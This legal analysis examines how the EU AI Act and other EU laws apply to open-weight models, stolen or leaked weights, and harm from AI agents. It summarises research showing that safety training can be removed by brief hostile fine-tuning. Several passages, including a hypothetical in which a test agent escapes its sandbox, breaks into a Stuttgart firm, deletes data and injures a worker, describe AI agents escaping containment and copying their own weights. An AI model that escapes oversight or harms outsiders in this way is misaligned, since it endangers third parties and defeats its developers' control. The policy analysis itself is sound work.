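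Article 93 applies only to providers. Someone who downloads the model or hosts a mirror of it doesn't become its provider just by having a copy, so the Commission can't use the article against them. Other laws set the duties of hosting platforms. The Act does cover companies that build AI systems on the model and sell them in Europe, and the authorities can act against a risky system even if they can't retrieve the underlying model. This would limit the model's commercial use, but it wouldn't stop someone from using a copy in private to plan a crime.

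A recall is still somewhat useful because fewer people will find the files if the best-known source removes them. It also serves as a warning to European businesses not to build on the model. But the Commission can't sensibly fine a developer for failing to retrieve copies it can't reach. The Commission would do better to ask whether the developer should have published the weights, because Article 55 required the developer to assess the risk of publishing them beforehand.

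### Removing safeguards from open models

A downloaded copy of a model has only the safeguards that the developer trained into it. A hosted chatbot usually also has separate filters that check questions and answers, but these run on the developer's servers and are not part of the model.

A published model's safeguards can often be removed with little further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that the usual methods for making a model refuse dangerous requests had often failed to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. They tried filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data instead. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

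The experiment used fairly small models and covered one kind of danger, so it doesn't prove that filtering would work against a frontier model's hacking skills, which overlap with ordinary programming. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models and that developers can't recall these models after release.

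These findings are a reason to act early. If the most durable safeguard is to leave certain material out of the training data, the developer has to decide what to exclude before the main training run. An order to add safeguards after release would come too late for the copies people already have.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

People who download a model can adapt it and publish their own version. The European Commission regards them as new providers only if their changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

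For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is therefore 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune that uses 10^21 FLOP is one ten-thousandth of that. If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold in the Act or the Guidelines.

| Original model | Does the modifier know its compute? | Modifier becomes a provider above |
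|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 10^25 FLOP |
| The same model | No | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ordinary GPAI model, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The same model | No | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The substitute figures have the odd effect that a company using 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the first model becomes a provider if the original developer kept its compute secret, but not if the developer disclosed it.

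A modifier that passes the limit for a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. Under recital 109, the modifier's training summary needs to cover only the data the modifier added.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. This helps a small company that adapts a model to legal documents, but the test also fails to cover the removal of safeguards, which takes little compute. With 10^21 FLOP, someone could train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 830 million tokens, nearly three times as much text as the largest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used.

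The one-third compute test is only indicative, so the Commission could still rely on its general principle that a modification matters if it significantly changes a model's systemic risk. A fine-tune that makes a model willing to help with cyberattacks may do so. But the modifier would object that the Commission published a threshold and then ignored it. Teichmann suggests guidance that considers how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, which would suit these cases better than a test based on compute.

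Even a broader test would reach only people who place the modified model on the market. Someone who removes the safeguards and keeps the result has not supplied it to anyone, and a hobbyist who shares it for free may not be acting commercially.

### Models released before August 2025

Providers of GPAI models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply with the Act. This deadline applies to Llama 4 if its release in April 2025 placed it on the EU market. Before the deadline, the Commission would struggle to penalise a provider for not meeting duties it still has time to prepare for.

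The Commission doesn't require these providers to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, to correct past actions if that can't be done, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such cases in the copyright policy and training summary.

For open weights, compliance in 2027 will therefore mostly affect paperwork and future versions. A developer can write the missing documentation and assess the model's risks, but this won't change files that people downloaded in 2025. The longer deadline also covers a model's whole life cycle, which the Commission reads broadly. A version released in 2026 could therefore benefit too, if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model that was on the market before the cut-off.

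### Chinese developers and the AI Office

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi.

None of these five is among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and neither is Meta. The list names 21 organisations, including Mistral, Google and OpenAI, and notes that xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, so a company that hasn't signed isn't necessarily breaking the law.

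It isn't publicly known whether the five Chinese developers have notified the AI Office of any systemic-risk models or appointed representatives in the EU. A developer with a qualifying open licence needs a representative only if its model carries systemic risk, so a missing representative would not always be a breach.

The training summary is a better test because every GPAI provider has to publish one, though older models have a later deadline. In August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal compliance talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Chinese companies were among the recipients of that month's requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission didn't name them.

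A Chinese developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in Europe could ignore such a request. The Commission can fine it, but collecting the money in China would be difficult, and ordering the model off the European market would have little effect on files already on European computers. The Commission has more influence over a Chinese developer that also sells access to a hosted version in Europe, because that developer has European revenue to lose.

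European authorities can at least examine the models without the developers' help. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure infrastructure, without having negotiated special access or licences with the developers. ENISA is also testing several Chinese models. The Joint Research Centre's tests are part of a research project, so they do not automatically count as the formal evaluation that Article 93 requires before a mitigation order, but the AI Office could use them to decide where to look.

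### Openness and irreversibility

These tests are good evidence for the benefits of openness. ENISA got access to Mythos only after months of negotiation. With an open-weight model, it can start testing as soon as it has downloaded the weights, and so can a university or a small security company that a frontier developer might never admit to a restricted programme.

Open weights also protect users from losing access. During the American restrictions on Mythos and Fable, European customers depended on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco. Nobody could have switched off an open model running on those customers' own servers. According to LB.ua, a leading German technology company is dropping Mistral in favour of Chinese open models, so they already compete with Europe's own.

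This permanence is also the main argument against publishing the most dangerous models. If a hosted model turns out to help people make weapons, the developer can fix it or shut it down, but once the weights are published, the developer can't undo a mistake in the risk assessment. The European Commission lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk.

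Supporters of openness can reply that one more release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available. Similarly, the Code doesn't require signatories to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The argument is sound for a weaker model, but it can't justify the first release at a new level of capability. After that release, the Code also no longer requires other signatories to protect their less capable models from theft.

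The four-month gap supports arguments on both sides. Keeping a dangerous capability closed may delay its spread only briefly if another developer soon publishes a comparable model. But four months is enough time to repair a lot of software, which is why defenders were given early access to Mythos.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries, and no common standard for when to publish an advanced model's weights. It proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety. This seems better than a general rule for or against open weights. Most models pose too little danger to justify losing the benefits of openness. The developer of a frontier model can offer hosted access first and publish the weights later if testing goes well. If it publishes them immediately, neither the developer nor the Commission can undo the release.

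## Who answers for a model whose weights are leaked or stolen?

The Act can hold a developer responsible for choosing to publish its model's weights. If someone else publishes or secretly copies them, there may be nobody who fits the Act's definition of a provider.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights free to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests over online copies, but the files kept circulating, and programmers were soon running the smaller versions on laptops.

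In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that it was an older Mistral model, built on Meta's Llama 2, and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He did not demand its removal, but suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

Both leaks happened before the Act existed. Under today's rules, whether each developer counted as its model's provider would depend on what it did before the leak. Mistral probably would have counted, because it had supplied Miqu to early-access customers, at least if one of them was in the Union. Meta's position is less clear. It may have supplied LLaMA to researchers in the Union, but it could argue that a free release for research was not a commercial activity.

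The Act's security duty would not have applied to either company, because it covers only systemic-risk models. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or one-eighteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Miqu was a similar size.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

No developer appears to have confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. The best-known incidents involved other kinds of exposure or copying.

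One leak concerned gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes screenshots of repositories with that name, on accounts that included OpenAI staff. The repositories disappeared, and OpenAI officially released the model in two sizes on 5 August 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

In April 2026, US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic about leaks of its source code. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), he warned that the United States would lose a national-security advantage if anyone replicated Claude. But a rival with the source code but not the weights would still have to train its own model.

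American security agencies have also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation. RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) lists networks of fraudulent accounts and bulk queries among the alleged methods. China calls the allegations groundless. Distillation doesn't require the original weights, because the copier trains its own model. If the copier sells that model in Europe, it is the provider under the Act's ordinary rules.

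### Whether a leak counts as supply

A developer places a model on the market by supplying it, and a developer whose model is stolen has not supplied it. The Blue Guide's test of an offer or agreement supports the same conclusion, because a hacker who copies the weights has no agreement with the developer.

Under a similar rule in trade-mark law, a brand owner normally cannot stop the resale of goods once it has put them on the European market or consented to someone else doing so. In *Zino Davidoff* (2001), the Court of Justice held that this consent must be unequivocal and that silence is not enough. If the AI Act worked the same way, neither a theft nor an upload by a customer's disloyal employee would place a model on the market.

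The analogy is limited because trade-mark law concerns whether an owner has given up a private right, while the AI Act protects the public, who face the same danger whether or not the developer consented. But the Court took a comparable approach to product liability in *Veedfald* (2001), where it said that a producer has not put a product into circulation if someone else removed it from the manufacturing process.

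The best evidence is probably the Act's recital 115, which lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers that a provider's cybersecurity should address. The drafters therefore had leaks in mind and treated them as security failures. Recital 97 does not mention leaks in its examples of placing a model on the market.

An accidental upload by the developer's own staff is harder to classify, because a company acts through its employees and the upload looks like an ordinary release to outsiders. The classification could matter for a model like gpt-oss, which OpenAI officially released three days after the GPAI duties began on 2 August 2025. If a mistaken upload before that date had counted as the first supply in the Union, OpenAI would have had until August 2027 to bring the model into compliance. It would be odd for a mistake to give a company two extra years,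 which is a reason to require a deliberate release.

A developer's reaction to a leak could also matter. Asking for credit, as Mensch did, is closer to consent than staying silent. His reaction made little difference because Mistral had already supplied Miqu to customers, but a developer that welcomed the spread of an unreleased model might be treated as having placed it on the market.

### Thieves, uploaders, hosts and product makers

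A thief who keeps the weights private can't be a provider, because they supply the model to nobody. Selling access is a commercial activity, but the thief still doesn't meet the requirement in Article 3(3) that a provider must have developed the model or had it developed.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit from selling public access to a stolen model. He argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He makes an exception for a stolen model that was not previously available to the public and offers the best performance for its price. Resale is therefore most plausible for unreleased models, for which the developer is least likely to have duties under the Act.

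Product law can hold importers and distributors of ordinary goods responsible, as well as manufacturers. The AI Act also includes importers and distributors, but defines these roles only for AI *systems*, so someone who sells a stolen model on its own in Europe is neither. The seller could become the provider of a modified version by retraining the model with enough computing power to pass the Commission's one-third test, but few thieves would pay for that much computing.

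An anonymous uploader usually isn't acting commercially. Even one who posts stolen weights to advertise a business hasn't developed the model. The AI Office would also have to identify the uploader before it could act.

In the Commission's view, a **hosting site** isn't the provider of a model when the model's developer uploads it. The same should be true when someone else uploads it, because the site still hasn't developed the model. Any duty to remove the files would have to come from other laws.

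A company that builds a product on leaked weights is easier to hold responsible. If it sells the product in Europe under its own name, it is the provider of an AI system and must meet whatever rules apply to that system. A recruitment tool, for example, will have to meet the high-risk rules regardless of how the company obtained the model inside it.

Responsibility for the model itself depends on whether the developer had released it. If the model was already on the Union market, the developer remains its provider. If it was unreleased, the closest rule in the Commission's guidelines covers models whose developers have excluded the Union. Under that rule, the company that brings such a model into the Union becomes its provider. The Commission would probably apply the same rule to a stolen, unreleased model, because its developer hasn't permitted anyone to use it anywhere.

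The company could object, as the Dutch hospital in the earlier example could, that it didn't develop the model. It could add that the guidelines assume the developer made the model available to somebody, which a theft victim did not do. Teichmann lends the Commission some support by observing that the Act attaches duties to whoever effectively controls an AI's introduction into the EU market, which here is the company. But a court would still have to reconcile this with the definition of a provider. A company using stolen weights also probably couldn't publish an accurate summary of the training data.

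### What the security duty requires

Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". A theft doesn't by itself prove that the provider breached this duty, since a determined state may get past good defences. A provider with poor defences can also be in breach before anyone steals anything.

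The Code of Practice is more specific and requires each signatory to set a security goal listing the attackers its defences should withstand. These include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory should expect given what its models can do or will soon be able to do.

The Code doesn't expressly name hostile states, but a frontier developer would find it hard to ignore them. In April 2026, American senators asked AI companies whether they could robustly secure their weights. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators called weights an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party and said they expected Chinese hackers to look for ways around companies' defences.

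Insider theft is easier to document. A former Google engineer named Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account over a year, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The files described chips and the software that links thousands of them. A judge sentenced him to just under 12 months in prison for stealing trade secrets.

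For weights that the developer has not published, the Code's measures include:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- access controls, with alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device;
- strong encryption in storage and in transit;
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory;
- hardware that isolates the weights while the model is running;
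- restrictions on physical access to the machines.

The Code also calls for background checks on staff and for outside security reviews. A signatory may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

Many of these measures are hard to enforce once a customer has a copy. Mistral had hidden an identifying mark, or watermark, in the leaked version of Miqu. A watermark can help trace a leak, but it doesn't prevent one.

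#### When protection starts and ends

Under the Code, protection should cover the model's whole life cycle, and a signatory may add measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. The life cycle includes the main training run, so a careful signatory would also protect the partly trained copies it saves during that run. Recital 115 is a little weaker because it qualifies protection throughout the life cycle with "if appropriate".

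The Code's security commitment ends when the weights become publicly available for download or the signatory securely deletes them. The Code doesn't require the signatory to be the one who publishes them, so read literally, a public leak also ends the commitment. That makes sense for the leaked weights, which are no longer secret. But a leak could also trigger the Code's exemption for models less capable than one anyone can download, which would lower the security standard for companies uninvolved in the theft. It would be safer to count only authorised releases.

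The provider should also report a theft. The European Commission says the AI Office interprets the Act's duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out. This non-binding interpretation extends the expectation to providers that haven't signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline.

### Fines for a model never sold in the Union

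Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties. A developer that sells a model only in the United States normally isn't the model's provider under the Act, so the Commission couldn't fine it for storing the weights carelessly, even if criminals stole them and used the model against European hospitals.

The developer would be more exposed to fines if it also sold other models in Europe. Suppose it sells model A there and keeps model B, from a separate pre-training run, on the same servers, and a thief takes only B. The Commission would struggle to fine the developer over B, but Article 55 required the developer to protect A and A's physical infrastructure. If the same weakness left both models open to theft, the Commission could fine the developer for failing to secure A, even though nobody took A. It would need evidence that A was badly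 protected, which an investigation of the break-in could help provide.

If A and B came from the same pre-training run, the Commission could treat them as one model under its broad reading. It could also argue that the developer had already placed B on the market by using it internally in the Union, though that argument is unsettled.

The developer might also release B in Europe after the theft. It would then become B's provider, and its risk assessment would have to account for the stolen copy, which it can't monitor or update. The Commission could fine the developer for security failures that continued after release. Punishing the earlier lapse would be harder, because the developer could argue that it was not yet a provider at the time. The pre-market exclusion is a weaker defence, because leaving a finished model on a badly protected server is arguably not research, testing or development.

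Teichmann argues that duties should fall on those who control a model and can foresee the harm it may do. By that standard, a developer should answer for careless storage regardless of where it sells its products, since only it could have prevented the theft.

### Duties by actor

The table assumes a systemic-risk model that nobody has modified. It marks an answer "settled" if the Act's wording gives it directly, and "inference" if it depends on recitals, guidelines or analogy. No court has ruled on any of these cases.

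| Actor | Model already on the EU market | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must secure the model and keep assessing its risks (settled); must report the theft (inference) | Doesn't become a provider because of the leak (inference) |
| Thief who keeps the weights private | No provider duties (settled) | No provider duties (settled) |
| Thief who sells access to the bare model | No provider duties (inference) | No provider duties (inference) |
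| Anonymous uploader | No provider duties (inference) | No provider duties (inference) |
| Hosting site | No provider duties (inference) | No provider duties (inference) |
| Company selling a product built on the weights | Duties for the AI system (settled); the developer keeps those for the model (inference) | Duties for the AI system (settled) and probably for the model (inference) |

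## Which other EU laws could reach what the Act misses?

A model can do harm in Europe even if no one counts as its provider under the AI Act. Other EU laws may still apply, because many of them are triggered by acts other than a sale, such as collecting personal data or breaking into a computer.

The GDPR governs the use of personal data. *Directive 2013/40/EU* (2013) requires member states to punish attacks on computer systems. The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for companies in important sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets them for products that contain software. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products. The table compares these and some less important laws as they stand in December 2026.

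| Law | Trigger | Frontier activity it could reach | What an authority or victim could do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Processing personal data, with a link to the Union | Training before release | Ban the processing, order erasure, impose fines, claim compensation | Dangers unrelated to personal data |
| Cyberattack directive | Intentional, unauthorised access or interference | Break-ins; theft of weights | Prosecute individuals, penalise companies | Attacks that no person intended |
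| NIS2 | Being a larger company in a listed sector | Security of internal networks and unreleased weights | Inspect, order improvements, impose fines | Developers with no listed activity in the Union |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Making a digital product available on the Union market | Flaws in apps and installed tools | Receive reports since September 2026; enforce security rules from December 2027 | Unreleased models |
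| Product Liability Directive | Marketing a product or putting it into service after 8 December 2026 | Released AI; some internal use in the Union | Claim compensation without proving fault | Companies' own losses; AI never supplied or used in the Union |
| Dual-Use Regulation | Exporting a listed item, or an unlisted one for certain dangerous uses | Sending weights out of the Union | Require an export licence | Training and imports |
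| Digital Services Act | Hosting content for users in the Union | Sites that host leaked weights | Send notices, order removal | Dangerous files that are legal |
| Whistleblower Directive | Reporting a breach of certain EU laws learned of through work | Hidden breaches of the AI Act | Resist dismissal and other retaliation | Dangerous conduct that breaks no covered law |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Running a data centre in the Union of at least 500 kilowatts | Sites used for training | See yearly energy figures | Who trains what |
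| Cloud and AI Development Act | None yet: still a proposal | Total computing capacity | Monitor shortages | Individual training runs |

### Personal data in training

The GDPR has no exclusion for work before release. It applies when someone processes personal data, and text collected from the web contains a lot of it. Opinion 28/2024 from the board of Europe's data-protection authorities (EDPB, 2024) covers both the development and the deployment of AI models. "Development" means every stage before deployment, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, so it includes the main training run.

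A developer needs a legal basis for using the data. Most rely on "legitimate interest", which means they must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the developer's. An authority can ask for this analysis during training.

The finished weights may also count as personal data. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. Authorities decide case by case and expect the developer to have evidence. A model that can recite a little-known person's biography would have trouble passing. If a model fails, storing it and using it internally are arguably also processing of personal data, and a theft of the weights could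 be a data breach that the developer must report within 72 hours.

Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities ban processing or order the erasure of data. Developers can't easily remove one person's data from trained weights, so an erasure order could in practice require them to retrain or delete the model. GDPR fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3% for breaches of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI.

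Authorities have already interrupted training in this way. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts at the request of the Irish authority. Two months later the authority took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok models, and X agreed to stop using the data. No other law in the table gives a European authority such a direct way to intervene during training.

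However, an authority can intervene only over personal data. X could go on developing Grok without the disputed posts. An authority worried that a model could attack power grids would need to find a problem with how the developer handled personal data, and the developer could fix that problem and keep building the same capability.

The GDPR's territorial reach is also limited. It applies to processing in the context of a company's EU establishment, and to processing by foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. A Californian developer with no European office or customers could argue that it does none of these things. Several authorities rejected a similar defence from Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from online photos, and fined it, but they have struggled to collect the money. Training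 a language model looks less like monitoring than Clearview's business did, because the developer isn't trying to follow or identify anyone.

### Attacks that nobody intended

The cyberattack directive applies whether or not a model is on the market. Article 4 requires member states to punish anyone who "intentionally and without right" seriously hinders or interrupts an information system, for example by deleting data. The European Union defines "without right" to include conduct that the system's owner hasn't authorised. Other articles cover illegal access and damage to data. Member states don't have to treat minor cases as crimes, according to the European Parliament's 2013 summary.

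Under Article 12, a member state has jurisdiction over an attack on a system in its territory even if the offender was elsewhere.

The difficulty is intent, because criminal law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person with a guilty mind. A prosecutor has to find a human who intended the attack, and an engineer who believed that the agents were attacking a simulated company didn't intend to attack a real one. Recital 17 of the directive likewise rules out liability under the directive for people who act without criminal intent, for instance because they don't know that access is unauthorised.

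National law may define intent more broadly than everyday speech. In Germany, a person who foresees a crime as possible and accepts that outcome acts with intent. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a laboratory can hardly claim that it never imagined an agent escaping. But an engineer who knew of the risk and trusted the sandbox to contain the agent was at most careless, and carelessness isn't enough for these offences. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if staff saw an agent attacking a real company and let the run continue to get their test result.

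Article 10 of the directive also makes companies liable for offences that a senior person commits for the company's benefit, and for those that a subordinate commits because of poor supervision. The second rule could apply to a badly run laboratory, but only if a human committed the offence. The directive works well against theft of weights, since the thief plainly means to break in.

### Security duties and incident reports

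The NIS2 Directive applies to companies rather than products. A covered company must manage security risks to the networks it uses to run its operations and provide its services. The duty therefore extends to servers that hold unreleased models, and it has no exclusion for research or testing.

The listed sectors include cloud computing but not the training of frontier models. A developer that sells access to a hosted model in Europe arguably provides a cloud service, because cloud computing under the directive includes software delivered over the internet. The list also includes organisations that mainly do applied research for commercial purposes, which might describe a laboratory in Paris that sells nothing yet.

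NIS2 could help where the AI Act gives the Commission little basis for a fine, as in the earlier example of the unsold model B, which was stolen from its developer's servers. If the developer counts as a cloud provider under NIS2, a national authority could treat its careless storage of B as a failure to secure its own network. For "essential" companies, which include large cloud providers, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover.

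NIS2 also requires reports of significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that notice. These duties are harder to apply to an escaped agent, because a company must report only incidents that significantly affect its own services. An agent could disable someone else's network while its developer's chatbot worked normally. National laws put the directive into effect, and Germany's has applied since December 2025, more than a year after the EU deadline.

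Until recently, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to disclose software flaws (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties changed that when they took effect on 11 September 2026, and the rest of the regulation generally applies from 11 December 2027. According to ComplexDiscovery, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must notify the national incident-response team and ENISA at the same time, through one platform. The platform opened on schedule, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

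The regulation covers only products made available on the Union market, as ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* explains. That includes a coding agent that customers install on their laptops but not an unreleased model. Recital 18 limits coverage of free and open-source software to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity (European Union, 2024).

The regulation might still reveal an escape indirectly. If an agent got into a company through an unknown flaw in its firewall, the firewall's maker might have to report the flaw within 24 hours. This duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw. Lawyers could argue about whether an agent in a test is malicious, but the maker will seldom know who or what carried out the attack, and would be wise to report it. The authorities would then know about the flaw, but not necessarily about the laboratory's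 involvement.

### Compensation for defective AI

Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product caused the damage. According to the directive's recitals, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI system's provider counts as a manufacturer. The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

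A hosted chatbot is therefore a product. It is less clear whether bare weights are, because the directive doesn't mention them and it excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that a file of numbers is information until someone builds software around it. But weights probably do count as a product, because the computer uses them, unlike source code, to produce the harmful output.

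The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Germany's new Product Liability Act likewise applies from 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The German act of 1989 still governs earlier products. Most models on sale in 2026 therefore start under the old rules, where the status of software was disputed. A substantial update might bring a model under the new rules.

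#### Internal use and open source

The directive covers more internal use than the AI Act does. "Putting into service" includes a product's first use in the Union as part of a business activity, if nobody has already placed the product on the market. A person who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. A developer that gives an unreleased coding agent to its Paris staff has therefore probably put a product into service. If the agent wiped a neighbour's family photos, the neighbour could claim compensation without having to settle the dispute over whether internal use places a *model* on the market.

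Free and open-source software is excluded only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't by itself count as making it available on the market, but charging for it does. So does requiring personal data in return, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A hobbyist who publishes a model would normally be exempt, but a company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid service probably wouldn't be. If a manufacturer builds a hobbyist's defective model into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable and the hobbyist is not. Germany has kept the exclusion, which appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's summary of the government's bill, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

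#### Who can claim, and against whom

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, namely death, personal injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. If an agent destroys a laptop that a freelancer uses for both work and personal purposes, she can claim for the laptop but not for her clients' files. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy aren't covered on their own.

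Claimants get help proving their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the court must also presume it, though the manufacturer can rebut this. German courts can demand evidence from third parties too, including market surveillance authorities, but a third party's refusal doesn't lead the court to presume a defect. To protect trade secrets such as training data, an expert can examine the material, with the other side's access limited to its lawyers.

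If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the injured person can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the Union. The directive defines a representative broadly, so the term may include the one a foreign GPAI provider must appoint under the AI Act. That would make the job much riskier than it looks. The German parliament has asked the government, in a non-binding resolution, to consider compulsory insurance for such representatives.

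Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive therefore does not cover a model trained and tested only in the United States.

### Exports, hosting sites, whistleblowers and data centres

The **Dual-Use Regulation** controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Its list includes some software for building or controlling tools that break into computers, but the 2025 version had no entry specifically for model weights. Exports can be electronic, so the Regulation could cover sending weights from Paris to a server abroad if the model met an existing entry. The list's notes generally exempt software already available without restrictions on passing it on, so most open weights would be exempt.

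The regulation's catch-all clauses can cover unlisted items, which could in principle include weights. They apply, for example, when an authority tells an exporter that an item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority. These clauses suit a sale of weights to one suspicious buyer better than a public upload, where the developer doesn't know who will download the file. The regulation also doesn't cover training a model or bringing one into the Union.

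Under the **Digital Services Act**, a site that hosts weights must let people report illegal content and must process their reports. It doesn't have to search everything it hosts, but it can lose its protection from liability if it knows that a file is illegal and doesn't remove it promptly. A developer whose weights leak can use this procedure by arguing that the copy infringes its trade secrets or copyright. Authorities can also order removal under national or EU law. None of this helps against a dangerous model that its developer published lawfully, because danger alone doesn't make a file illegal.

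The **Whistleblower Directive** has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, through Article 87 of the Act. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants, among others, from retaliation if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach. An engineer could be protected even if a court later decided that the Act didn't apply to the model. But an engineer who knows that the Act doesn't cover a dangerous experiment has no breach of the Act to report, and would have to rely on another field the Directive covers, such as data protection or network security. An employee in San Francisco who is dismissed by an American employer would in practice depend on American law.

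The **Energy Efficiency Directive** requires data centres in the Union with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy, water and heat figures each year, unless they serve only defence or civil protection. The 90-day training run described earlier needed 2 × 10^23 operations a day, or about 2.3 × 10^18 a second. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the other equipment, the run takes about 5,800 chips and 8 megawatts, well above the threshold. The site would have to report, but its annual figures wouldn't show whether it had trained a model or spent the year answering customers' questions.

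As proposed on 3 June, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) wouldn't change this. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Article 15 would have the Commission monitor available computing capacity, demand and the gap between them, but wouldn't require developers to report particular runs. Other articles would give public computing time to frontier AI projects that involve at least three member states. The selection criteria don't include safety, although it would be an obvious condition for public support. The bill was still a proposal in August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026).

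### An accident in Stuttgart

Suppose an American developer trains a model in Oregon and tests its hacking skills there in January 2027. The developer sells other models in Europe, but this one comes from a separate pre-training run and has not been supplied to anyone. Someone has misconfigured the test environment, so an agent gets onto the internet, treats a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart as part of the exercise and breaks into its network. It copies staff records and deletes production data. A machine restarts unexpectedly and injures a worker. The factory stops production for a week, and the company loses 4 million euros.

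The AI Act probably doesn't apply, because the testing took place before release and the developer isn't the model's provider. The results under the other laws are as follows.

| Law | Result in Stuttgart |
|---|---|
| GDPR | The company must normally report the data breach; the developer's responsibility is disputed |
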